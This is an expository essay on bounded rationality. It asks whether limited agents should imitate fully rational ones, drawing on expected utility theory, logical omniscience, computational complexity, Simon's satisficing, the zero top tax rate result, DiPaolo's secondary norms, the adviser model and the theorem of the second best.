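# Bounded rationality: whether limited agents should imitate fully rational ones

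## What are a fully rational agent and a bounded one?

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents with limited time, memory and computing power reason and decide, and how they ought to. The field developed in contrast to an older idea from economics and decision theory, the fully rational agent. This agent has consistent preferences, holds degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, sees every logical consequence of those beliefs and always picks the act with the best expected result. No such agent exists, but decision theorists still use it as a standard. A natural response for someone who knows the standard but cannot meet it is to copy the ideal agent wherever they can tell what it would do. Whether they should depends on what the ideal consists of and how much of it they cannot achieve.

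### The ideal agent

The theory starts from preferences among prospects. A prospect is a list of a choice's possible consequences and their probabilities, such as an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions ranks prospects as if it had assigned a number to each consequence and taken the average, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the conditions as ordering, continuity and independence.

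Ordering has two parts, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, for any two prospects P and Q, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then it likes P at least as much as R. Continuity, also called the Archimedean condition, means that if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which a gamble that yields P with probability p and R otherwise is exactly as good as Q. This rules out preferring one thing infinitely more than another. Independence means that if P is at least as good as Q, then a gamble between P and any third prospect R is at least as good as the same gamble with Q in place of P.

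An agent that meets these conditions has a utility function u, which gives each consequence a number, and it likes P at least as much as Q exactly when V(P) ≥ V(Q), where

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

for consequences x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. V(P) is the expected utility of P.

If we assume for simplicity that utility equals money, the gamble above has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, so the agent prefers the first gamble. The same numbers illustrate the other conditions. A sure €5 lies between losing €10 and winning €20, so continuity requires some probability of winning that makes the gamble exactly as good as the sure €5. Here that probability is one half. If a coin toss first decides whether each gamble takes place, with no money changing hands on tails,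 the expected utilities become 2.5 and 0, and the agent still prefers the first gamble.

Here the agent already knows the probabilities. Outside games of chance it usually has to supply its own, so decision theorists add an account of credences, which are degrees of belief written as numbers between 0 and 1. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. For example, a certainty gets 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. Someone who gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* pairs these constraints with a rule for learning, called conditionalization. When the agent learns E, its new credence in A should be its old credence in A and E together, divided by its old credence in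 E. Suppose it gave 0.25 to a falling barometer and 0.2 to a falling barometer followed by rain. Once it sees the barometer fall, its credence in rain becomes 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8.

An agent that changes its mind only in this way never loses what it has learned, because E keeps a credence of 1 from then on. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* concludes that an ideal agent would still know what it had for dinner on every day of its life.

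### Logical omniscience and the digit of pi

The laws of probability also require a coherent agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1, and to consider a conclusion at least as probable as any premise that entails it. The agent must therefore be certain of every theorem, however long the proof. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

People are nowhere near fully rational. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines an offer of £100 to anyone who can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that nobody doubts, so a coherent agent would be sure of it and collect the money. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess, either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each can force a draw. Two ideal players who cared only about the result would know which of these is true, so before the first move they would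 agree to a draw or one of them would resign.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had helped found the theory of personal probability, raised the difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes the digit, so a coherent agent must give credence 1 to the right digit and 0 to the other nine. A person who wants to comply with the theory therefore has to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

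If the prize is €10, a blind guess, which wins one time in ten, appears to be worth €1. Computing the digit secures the full €10, so the computation is worth at most €9, and anyone who would have to spend more than that on computer time does better to guess. This advice is plainly sensible, but the calculation behind it gives each digit a credence of one tenth, which the theory does not allow. Savage asked whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox but could not prove it. Ian Hacking, who took up the problem in the same year, called it entirely general.

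Logical omniscience requires an agent to know all the digits of pi at once, along with every other theorem. Working out a digit near the start may only be wasteful, but no physical machine has the time or memory to work out a remote enough one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several responses to this problem. I. J. Good, a statistician, suggested replacing the digit with an accomplice who knows it and reveals only part of what he knows. One can be coherently unsure what the accomplice knows, but this replaces the question about the digit with one about the accomplice. Bruno de Finetti would admit only possibilities that a finite procedure can verify. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane kept the ideal unchanged and introduced an index of incoherence, which gives some meaning to the idea that one imperfect agent is closer to the ideal than another.

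### Tractable and NP-hard problems

Savage's bettor lacks the resources for one calculation. Computer scientists ask more generally how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger.

For an agent that forms credences it can grow very fast. With 50 logically independent propositions and no simplifying assumptions, the agent needs a number for every combination of true and false among them, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* counts 2⁵⁰ combinations, a little over 1.1 quadrillion. Each further proposition doubles the table. Checking beliefs for consistency by brute force has the same trouble. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak for the case of 140 independent beliefs, where there are about 1.4 × 10⁴² items to check and an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (The entry calls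 the items pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The figure matches 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways in which 140 claims can be true or false.)

A problem is tractable when some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts such methods with brute-force searches, where the number of steps grows at least exponentially. At a million steps a second, a method that takes n² steps handles an input of size 50 in 0.0025 seconds, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 36 years. At size 60, the first takes 0.0036 seconds and the second more than 36,000 years. Doubling the machine's speed increases the input size that the exponential method can handle in a given time by only one. The definition is rough, since a method that takes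 n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable despite being useless in practice, but it separates practical methods from impractical ones well enough for most purposes.

"NP-hard" problems probably have no tractable method. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* explains the background with a jigsaw puzzle. Finding the right arrangement may take a painstaking search, but anyone can see at a glance whether a finished puzzle is correct. NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, whether or not one can find it quickly. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that some problems in NP are so general that every other problem in NP can be restated as one of them. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for the whole class. Nobody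 has found such a method or proved that none exists, and IEEE's *Complexity theory* calls this the central unresolved question.

Showing that a task is NP-hard gives strong evidence, but not proof, that no fast general method exists for it. The result also concerns only the worst case, so a jigsaw with a clear picture may be easy even if jigsaws in general are not. With those reservations, the outlook for the ideal agent is discouraging. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports that maximising expected utility and conditionalizing are both intractable in general.

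### Simon's programme

Economists met the problem before complexity theory existed. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone with ample knowledge of his situation, stable preferences and enough computational skill to find his best option. Simon saw no evidence that people perform, or could perform, such computations when facing complex choices. He proposed replacing this "global rationality" with a kind that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. Competition Policy International, a journal that reprinted the paper, dates the phrase "bounded rationality" to Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*.

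Simon treated an agent's limits as part of its problem. An animal's capacity to calculate restricts what it can do, just as its top speed does, so some of what theorists call the environment may lie, he wrote, "within the skin of the biological organism". He also simplified the agent's goal. The agent sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, divided by an aspiration level, instead of ranking them on a fine scale of utilities. It then takes the first satisfactory option it finds, a strategy now called satisficing. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

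Simon used the sale of a house as an example. The owner counts any price of $15,000 or more as good enough. Although $25,000 is better than $16,000, the owner may not be able to compare the two offers, because buyers may come one at a time and each may need an answer before the next appears. In an appendix, Simon derived the best possible rule for this case, which is to set each day's lowest acceptable price equal to what one would expect to get by keeping the house that day and pricing it optimally afterwards. The owner needs virtually complete information about the probabilities of all later offers to use this rule. An owner without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in until somebody meets it, without calculating any probabilities. Simon also used chess to show how much a search for a good enough option can reduce computation. A middle-game position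 has about 10²⁴ legal continuations over sixteen moves. By looking for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon kept expected utility as the norm for rational choice in his early writings. He called actual human rationality an extremely crude approximation to the ideal of global rationality. But he also distinguished how an organism should behave given its limits from how to extend its powers so that it could act more rationally by the standard of a fuller model.

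The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes three kinds of theory. A descriptive theory explains or predicts the decisions people make, a normative theory sets the standard for evaluating decisions, and a prescriptive theory recommends what particular agents should do, given their abilities. In arithmetic, the normative standard is Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers and their addition and multiplication. A study of how children add is descriptive, and a school curriculum is prescriptive. It would make little sense to teach six-year-olds the axioms, even though the axioms determine which of their sums are right. Whether to copy the ideal agent is likewise a prescriptive question, so one can accept expected utility as the standard for choices and still doubt that "act like an expected-utility maximiser" is good advice.

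### Should a bounded agent copy the ideal?

In *AMA*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2020) argued that the advice to imitate fully rational agents is often bad. Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, was answering readers' questions on an effective altruism forum. One reader asked whether it is irrational to be ambiguity averse, that is, to prefer options with known odds to options with unknown odds, other things equal. The reader also asked whether a rational agent must have one definite set of probabilities for everything it is unsure about (a single joint probability distribution) or may use ranges.

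Cotton-Barratt answered on 29 August 2020 that the debate mostly comes from using the word "rational" for two different things. A fully rational actor, he wrote, would not be ambiguity averse and would commit to a single probability distribution. For a boundedly rational actor, ambiguity aversion is a very useful heuristic, especially when agents who could gain from the actor's loss helped design the situation. Such an actor can also reasonably use probability ranges. Knowing only that an event seems 10% to 20% likely may be enough to decide what to do, and if it isn't, the actor can consider whether a sharper estimate is worth the time. He considered it a bad but common assumption, often an implicit one, that boundedly rational actors should mimic fully rational ones when they can work out what those would do. He thought a theorem about top tax rates showed a closely analogous mistake.

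The next day he also proposed studying how agents behave under weaker and weaker computational constraints. The aim would be to find out which properties of the fully rational agent appear in reasonable time and hold for any sufficiently powerful bounded agent, and which appear only in the limit, when the agent's powers of comprehension are large compared with the world it faces.

He offered these as informal comments, and they contain hypotheses and sketches of reasons but no proof. He had last looked at the literature five or six years earlier, and not thoroughly, and he did not know whether anyone in the field already held the view. He had once thought ambiguity aversion was simply irrational, but he had changed his mind.

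Cotton-Barratt rejected the view that a bounded agent should do what the ideal agent would do wherever it can work out what that is. This view can be called the imitation assumption. A related view, the approximation thesis, is that the closer an agent comes to the ideal, the better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this thesis as a common answer to the question of how standards for ideal agents apply to people. For example, nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, but a reflective adult checks more of them than a young child does and is more rational by that measure.

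One can hold either of these claims without the other. The imitation assumption is about individual acts and traits, whereas the approximation thesis is about the agent as a whole and assumes there is some way to measure how far it is from the ideal. Cotton-Barratt's reply to a reader who asked what goes wrong with mimicry is compatible with the approximation thesis. He said that an actor might match fully rational behaviour exactly in one respect and, by doing so, become a worse approximation to full rationality overall.

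## If you know what an ideal agent would do, should you do the same?

An agent that never makes mistakes would waste time by double-checking how it divided a restaurant bill. People do get bills wrong, so they sometimes should check. Schwarz uses this example in a post on his philosophy blog, *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, to explain a distinction that the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo drew in 2019 between primary norms, which are for infallible agents, and secondary norms, which are for fallible ones.

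Secondary norms can demand the opposite of what the primary ones do, rather than demanding the same thing with more tolerance for falling short. In the bill example, the ideal agent should not check and the ordinary diner should, so a diner who copied the ideal agent would be doing the wrong thing. He could copy it, since anyone can skip a check, whereas he could not match an ideal agent's knowledge of a remote digit of pi.

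Suppose a diner splitting a bill gets one division in twenty wrong. A wrong total costs €10 to sort out, and a check that would catch the error takes 10 cents' worth of effort. On average the check saves 0.05 × €10, or 50 cents, so it is worth making. For an infallible agent, the same check would save nothing and waste 10 cents' worth of effort. The diner and the ideal agent have the same goal and the same bill, and differ only in how likely they are to be wrong.

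The imitation assumption is useful only for behaviour that the agent can recognise and reproduce, such as not checking the total. A defender could reply that the ideal agent puts down the right total, and that a diner who checks is copying this. But "put down the right total" doesn't help someone who is unsure what the total is.

### Certainty about a proof

The same thing can happen with credences. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) imagines proving a fairly complex theorem of logic and checking the proof several times. Coherence requires him to be certain of the theorem. But he knows from balancing his chequebook that he can go over a calculation repeatedly and still be wrong, and he thinks he should not bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. (If the house is worth $300,000, the bet is a bad one if the chance of a mistake exceeds about one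 in six million.) Christensen concludes that he would be less rational with the coherent credence of 1 than with a credence slightly below 1.

He considers the reply that a correct proof is the best possible reason for certainty, and therefore also a reason to dismiss any doubt about the proof. He answers by imagining that a colleague warns him someone has drugged people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who take it prone to errors in reasoning, and the only symptom they notice is sweaty palms. His palms are sweating. Even if he happens to be among the immune 1% and his proof is sound, it would be irrational to ignore the warning. If the proof alone justified certainty, he could ignore the warning.

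DiPaolo applied his distinction to disagreement. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one becomes confident that a defendant is guilty, the other that he is innocent. On the Right Reasons view, whoever judged the evidence correctly should stay confident. Conciliationists think that each should become less confident on learning of the other's verdict. As Schwarz explains, DiPaolo took Right Reasons to be correct for ideal agents and conciliationism for fallible ones. Schwarz is inclined to agree but would like an argument for it, because some philosophers think that one should accept certain risks of error and not compensate for them. For example, white things look red under red light, but many philosophers hold that someone who is in fact looking at a red thing should be confident that it is red.

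It is also unclear when agents should follow secondary norms instead of primary ones. DiPaolo answered that a disposition to make mistakes is enough. Schwarz objects that some people break the primary norms only because they do not try to follow them, and arguably these people should follow the primary norms. He also asks whether the actual risk of error matters or the agent's evidence about that risk. Christensen's drug example suggests that evidence matters at least sometimes, since the logician who is immune to the drug is in no special danger of error but should still lose confidence.

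Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that a person can rationally double-check something she already knows, because checking can make her certain or make her belief more resilient. An ideal agent is already certain of arithmetic, so it would gain neither benefit from double-checking a sum.

### The zero top tax rate

Cotton-Barratt's own analogy came from the theory of optimal taxation, in which economists look for the tax schedule that best balances redistribution against the incentive to work. Efraim Sadka, in 1976, and Jesús Seade, in 1977, proved that under the best schedule the person with the highest income faces a marginal tax rate of zero, meaning they would pay no tax on the next dollar they earned.

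Suppose the highest earner makes $1 million and faces a marginal rate of 40%. She stops there because she would want more than 60 cents for the effort of earning another dollar, and 60 cents is all she would keep. Now the government abolishes tax on income above $1 million. It loses no revenue, because nobody was earning more than that and she still pays the same tax on her first million. She now keeps all of each further dollar, so she works until she would want a full dollar for the effort of earning another. If she reaches that point at $1.1 million, and the amount she would want rises steadily along the way, she would have done the extra work for $80,000. She gets $100,000 for it, so she is $20,000 better off. The change helps her and hurts nobody, so the old schedule cannot have been the best one. The same argument applies to any other positive rate at the top.

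This reasoning does not work at lower incomes. A cut in the marginal rate at $200,000 encourages people who earn about that much to work more, but it also reduces the tax bill of everyone who earns more. Nobody earns more than the top earner, so a cut at that income loses no revenue from people above. The theorem therefore depends on there being a highest income and on the tax-setter knowing what it is. It also assumes that taxpayers respond rationally and that their preferences have no sudden jumps. The zero rate applies only to the top earner's last dollar, and the rest of her income can still be taxed heavily.

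For actual top earners, economists use a different result, the Diamond–Saez rate, which Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001. Take a tax bracket that starts at income z, and let m be the average income of the people in it. If the government raises the bracket's rate τ by a small amount Δ, it gains (m − z)Δ per person, because only income above z is subject to the higher rate. It also loses something, because people report less income when they keep less of it. The elasticity e is the percentage by which their average income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. The loss per person is then τ·e·m·Δ/(1 − τ). Revenue is highest when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

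τ = 1/(1 + a·e), where a = m/(m − z).

The formula assumes that an extra dollar for a top earner is worth almost nothing compared with a dollar of revenue. Without that assumption, the best rate is not the one that raises the most revenue.

In the United States in 2007, the top 1% of taxpayers started at an income of about $400,000 and earned about $1.2 million on average, so a was 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. With e = 0.25, a mid-range estimate, the best rate is 1/1.375, or about 73%. The actual top rate, with federal and state taxes combined, was about 42.5%. A high estimate of e, 0.57, lowers the best rate to 54%.

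The value of a changes little even among much higher incomes. The 400 highest incomes of 2007 started at $138.8 million and averaged $344.8 million, so a is about 1.67. The values of m and z become equal only when z reaches the highest income. At that point a becomes infinite and the formula gives a rate of zero, in agreement with Sadka and Seade.

Someone who has heard of the theorem and wants to act like the ideal tax-setter must decide where the zero rate should begin. Nobody will reach it if she sets the point too high, and the cost can be large if she sets it too low. A zero rate that began at the threshold for the top 400 would have exempted about $82 billion of income in 2007. Even if she chose the right point, she would only encourage one person to work a little more.

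Part of this problem comes from missing information rather than bounded rationality. A fully rational tax-setter who did not know the highest income would not choose a zero rate either. If she treats top earners' potential incomes as random draws from a distribution like the one in the tax data, 1/(1 + a·e) is still the best rate. Schwarz has a related doubt about one of DiPaolo's examples, in which a doctor knows that one of two drugs will cure her patient and the other will kill him, but not which is which. DiPaolo thought that ideally she should give the drug that cures, but that she should give neither because she may fail to do so. Schwarz suggests that the case may instead show the difference between what is best in fact and what is best given her information. A perfectly rational doctor with the same information would also give neither.

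Cotton-Barratt therefore described a case in which the tax-setter has all the information she needs. Giant spreadsheets list every taxpayer's preferences, so in principle she could calculate the best schedule, but the calculation is too messy for her to finish. She knows for certain that the best schedule has a zero rate at the top, but she cannot work out where the top is. Since a zero rate there matters little, she will probably choose a schedule without one, even though she is sure that her choice is not optimal.

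This example is weaker evidence against the imitation assumption than the restaurant bill. The tax-setter knows one feature of the ideal schedule but not the schedule itself. Someone who recommends copying the ideal only where you can work out what it would do can reply that the tax-setter has not worked it out. The example does count against copying one known feature and guessing the rest. The diner, by contrast, knows everything about the relevant behaviour and still should not copy it.

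### The ideal agent as an example and as an adviser

Philosophers who study reasons for action have met the same difficulty. Bernard Williams argued that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would be motivated to do if she deliberated soundly. In one of his examples, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the glass in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. He wants to drink from the glass but has no reason to, because he would lose the desire if he knew what was in it. This suggests that we can find out what a person has reason to do by consulting a more rational version of that person.

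*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) explains two ways to use an ideal agent as a guide, with an example that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake the opponent's hand. If she treats that version as an example to copy, she should walk over too, but then she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. Smith proposed asking instead what the rational version would want the actual player to do, given how angry she is. The rational version would want her to leave the court and calm down.

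In a review of Smith's paper, Overton (1996) described the second approach as seeking practical advice for someone in your current psychological state. This approach also avoids the conditional fallacy. People often have reason to gather information or become more rational. A fully informed and fully rational agent has no such reason, so treating it as an example implies that nobody else does either. An ideal adviser can still tell a student to study, even though it has nothing to learn itself.

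Double-checking fits this pattern. The ideal diner does not check his own sums, but he would tell a friend who gets one sum in twenty wrong to check. He would also tell Cotton-Barratt's tax-setter not to guess where to put a zero rate.

The adviser has to decide which of the agent's shortcomings to treat as fixed. He gives the squash player dangerous advice if he ignores her anger, but he will let the man drink petrol if he treats all of an agent's beliefs and desires as fixed. Tubert proposes that the adviser take as given what the agent is capable of doing and any desires that do not rest on other desires. He may correct desires that the agent reached by reasoning, such as a wish to drink from this particular glass, because false beliefs or bad reasoning can produce them. A bounded agent's limits on memory and speed are clearly part of what it is capable of doing. A habit of careless reasoning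 is harder to classify, since the agent might be able to break it.

### Professor Procrastinate

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) discusses a case of this harder kind. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, and the worst is that he accepts and never writes it. If he declines, the editor can find someone else. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it.

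Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists think he ought to decline, because of what he would do after accepting. According to *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute is about whether what a person would do plays any role in determining what they ought to do.

Suppose a finished review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing the review is worth 0. If Procrastinate would write the review with probability q, accepting has an expected value of 10q, which is better than declining only when q is above one half. An ideal agent is certain to write the review, so it accepts. If Procrastinate also accepts but his q is 0.1, his expected value is 1, when he could have had 5 by declining.

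Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they did not think actualism excuses Procrastinate. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they held that he ought to say no and also that he ought to say yes and then write. This looks like a contradiction, because he cannot do both. They answered that he ought to say no only because he would not write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that would no longer be true, and he would have done everything he ought to do. They held that any ethical theory must make it possible for a person to do everything he ought to do.

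Possibilists can agree that a friend should advise Procrastinate to decline, since the friend has no control over what he does later. They deny that he therefore ought to decline, because if that followed, he could escape any obligation by being disposed to neglect it. If they are right, good advice for an agent can differ from what the agent ought to do, and the adviser model identifies only the good advice.

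This disagreement matters less when a bounded agent actually cannot do what an ideal agent would. The two sides disagree about Procrastinate because he can write the review. If he couldn't, both could tell him to decline. Likewise, an agent without enough memory to finish an ideal calculation should not start it merely because an ideal agent would. The restaurant bill is an intermediate case, because the diner can divide correctly and usually does, but deciding to divide correctly does not guarantee that he will.

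### What ideal norms are for

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr defends studying the ideal even if people should often depart from it. On her account, what someone ought to do is whatever is best among the possibilities that remain once we treat certain circumstances as fixed. Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But it is now 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These two statements are compatible because only the second treats her lateness as fixed.

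Carr thinks that ideal and ordinary norms for belief are related in the same way. One ought to conditionalize and never forget evidence, but given that one has forgotten some, one ought to have credences that fit the evidence one remembers. Both norms use the same ranking of belief states from better to worse, but the second excludes some of the better states because the agent's limits make them unattainable. The fewer limits we treat as fixed, the closer the ordinary norms get to the ideal ones.

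Carr considers an objection from the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of ideal theories of justice. A hiker can compare two mountains in front of her without knowing which is the tallest in the world. Likewise, someone comparing two imperfect methods may not need a description of a perfect one. Carr replies that only the top of the ranking is independent of convention and context. Carr argues that the ranking below it depends on which limits we treat as fixed, and that nothing settles which ones we should. Her example is whether she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend. Her skeleton would allow it after a few years of stretching, but she would fall if she tried today. Whether it is true that she can depends on whether we treat her stiff muscles as fixed.

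Carr also discusses a case in which limited reasoners should be stricter than ideal ones. The mathematician Lagrange proved that every natural number is the sum of four squares (7, for example, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). In Carr's case, a fictional Lagrange infers this theorem from the basic axioms of arithmetic in one step. The inference is valid, and an ideal agent could make it, but most people would treat it as a lucky guess. According to Carr, people learn from one another only if they can trust each other's reasoning, and limited people can keep track of only a small set of shared rules. They therefore reject many valid inferences that they cannot assess.

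None of this supports the imitation assumption, and Carr does not claim that it does. She holds that the ideal rules determine only what ranks highest, and that satisfying more of them is not always better than satisfying fewer. She defends the ideal as an account of what good reasoning consists of, and one can accept that account while still telling a diner to check the bill.

### When copying is safe

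Christensen separates the features that make an ideal agent rational from those that are mere side effects of its being ideal. His examples of the first kind include freedom from wishful thinking and the ability to predict a policy's effects without regard to one's own interests. As an example of the second kind, an ideal agent might be confident that some conscious beings cannot remember ever making a mistake in reasoning, because it is one of them, but other agents need not believe this.

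A person can use this distinction by asking why the ideal agent behaves as it does, and whether the reason applies to her too. The ideal diner skips the check because he never errs, which is not true of her. The ideal logician is certain of the theorem for the same reason. But an ideal agent ignores its hopes when it estimates the chance of rain because hoping for sunshine is not evidence of sunshine, and that is true for anyone, however slowly they think. In such cases copying is reasonable, as long as the agent has no other fault that her wishful thinking happens to offset. (Economists study complications of this sort under the general theorem of the second best.)

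Copying the ideal agent is also safe when someone else does the part you can't. A person who could never factor 82,717 in ten seconds can still multiply two primes that a friend suggests, see that the product is right, and give the ideal agent's answer.

Morton's *Fools ape angels* describes two strategies for someone who cannot meet an ideal in full. On the A strategy, she does as many of the things an ideal agent would do as she can. On the B strategy, she follows a different list that she can complete, if this gives better results than a serious attempt at the ideal. That list may include nothing the ideal agent would do, not even the easy things. Roughly, the A strategy works when doing many of the things the ideal agent would do is an acceptable substitute for doing all of them. Morton thinks it is often hard to know when this is so, because in many intractable problems the best answer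 changes abruptly as the problem grows. One of his examples is finding the shortest telegraph network that joins a number of points, where the planner may add extra junctions. The best network for n points gives little idea of the best network for n + 1, so a planner who solves a smaller problem exactly and builds on the result may end up with a network far longer than the shortest one.

### Can the agent work out the advice?

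In the adviser model, the ideal agent is still an authority on what to do, but the actual agent need not copy its behaviour. She does have to work out what the adviser would recommend, which can be difficult, as in Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of pi. An ideal adviser knows the digit. If it is a 7, he would advise the bettor to say "seven". This is good advice and she could follow it, but she cannot find out what it is without computing the digit.

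If the adviser were forbidden to reveal anything the bettor had not worked out herself, he would tell her to guess unless the calculation took little enough effort to be worth doing. She can use this advice, but it only tells her what would be best for someone with her knowledge and abilities to do. The adviser's own powers now contribute only the assurance that he has answered this question correctly. She might get it wrong, and in a more complicated case she could spend more effort deciding whether to calculate than the calculation would take.

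The model is most useful where an agent's limits and their consequences are easy to see. The squash player can tell without computation that she should leave the court, and a diner who has often got bills wrong knows that he should check this one. For the tax-setter, the model rules out guessing where to put the zero rate but does not supply a schedule. To find a good one, she needs advice about which procedure to use, that is, which of the calculations she can do tend to produce good schedules. Morton suggests that such advice should come from the psychology of reasoning, above all from the study of people's errors, which an agent may be able to consult even when it cannot consult an ideal adviser.

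## Does coming closer to the ideal make a bounded agent better off?

A bounded agent that should not copy the ideal agent act by act might still try to resemble it as closely as possible overall. This would be good advice if coming closer to the ideal always made an agent better off, a claim called the approximation thesis. In 1996, the philosopher Lyle Zynda gave a reason to believe something like this when he compared a thinker to a machinist who receives the specification for a cylinder. No lathe can turn a perfect cylinder, but the specification still shows which imperfect parts are better than others. Zynda thought that coherence guides credences in the same way.

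The machinist can measure how far a part is from a perfect cylinder and has good reason to think rounder parts work better. For an agent, it is much less clear what counts as close to the ideal and whether closer is better.

### Four meanings of "closer"

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, separates four things that people may mean by approximating an ideal.

One way to come closer to the ideal is to reproduce as many of its features as possible. In Daoust's example, the ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100. If nobody comes, baking cake for 100 reproduces a feature of the ideal but wastes the cake. The tax-setter who adopts a zero top rate and guesses the rest of the schedule makes a similar mistake.

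Another way to approximate the ideal is to preserve the relationships within it. The ideal party has one piece of cake for each guest, and a host with no guests can preserve this relationship by baking nothing. This seems much more sensible.

In a third sense, coming closer to the ideal means bringing each quantity as near as possible to its ideal value. This works only if the outcome improves steadily as the quantities approach those values. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, describe a saver whose adviser recommends putting an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund, but who has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, she should pay in the $900. If instead it pays a single $1,000 bonus to anyone who contributes at least $1,000, her $900 earns no bonus, and in their example contributing without the bonus is a bad use of money, even though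 $900 is equally close to the ideal under both policies.

In the last sense, coming closer to the ideal means getting close to the most value one could get. The approximation thesis is then trivially true, but it gives no guidance, because being told to choose a valuable option doesn't help an agent find out which option is most valuable.

Preserving relationships is therefore the most promising of the four as practical advice. Economists have known since 1956 that it can also fail.

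### The theorem of the second best

That year Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published "The General Theory of Second Best". They considered someone who wants to make a quantity F, such as welfare, as large as possible. F depends on at least three variables, x₁ to xₙ, and a constraint G limits which combinations are available, as a budget does. At the best point,

F′ᵢ/F′ₙ = G′ᵢ/G′ₙ for each i from 1 to n − 1.

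Here F′ᵢ is the rate at which F grows as xᵢ increases, and G′ᵢ is the rate at which that increase uses up the budget. The formula means that the ratio between the benefits of a little more of each of two goods must equal the ratio between the amounts of budget they use. Otherwise, one could increase F by giving up some of one good to get more of the other.

Suppose the agent cannot meet the first of these conditions because F′₁/F′ₙ has to equal, say, twice G′₁/G′ₙ. According to the theorem, the best point still available may violate the other conditions too, even though the agent could still satisfy them. The theorem requires at least three variables because two variables give only one condition, which leaves no others once it fails.

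Daoust illustrates this with fruit. Let a, b and c be amounts of apples, bananas and cherries. Welfare is ab + bc + ca, and the available combinations are those for which

a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1.

Welfare is highest, at about 1.218, with 0.577 apples and 0.668 each of bananas and cherries. Two conditions hold at this point, one relating apples to cherries and the other relating bananas to cherries. Bananas and cherries play the same part in both formulas, and for positive amounts the second condition requires equal quantities of them.

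Suppose the benefit of apples relative to cherries has to be twice their relative cost. The best remaining combination is 0.328 apples, 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries, which gives a welfare of about 1.108. Someone who kept bananas and cherries equal, because they are equal in the ideal, would have about 0.300 apples and 0.790 each of bananas and cherries, and a lower welfare of about 1.097 (calculated from the unrounded amounts).

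She does worse by keeping bananas and cherries equal, the part of the ideal that she can still reach. The mistake is small in this case. It reduces welfare by only 0.011, on top of the 0.110 lost to the obstacle itself. The theorem shows that preserving a relationship can be a mistake, but one has to know the formulas to find out how serious it is.

### When the theorem applies

The result depends on whether one can choose the best amount of each thing without considering the others. Daoust describes three signs that one cannot. Some things are useful only together, like a car and petrol. Some are substitutes, like a second car that matters only when the first breaks down. Others are enjoyable separately but bad in combination, like driving and drinking alcohol. In all these cases, losing one thing changes how much of the others one should want.

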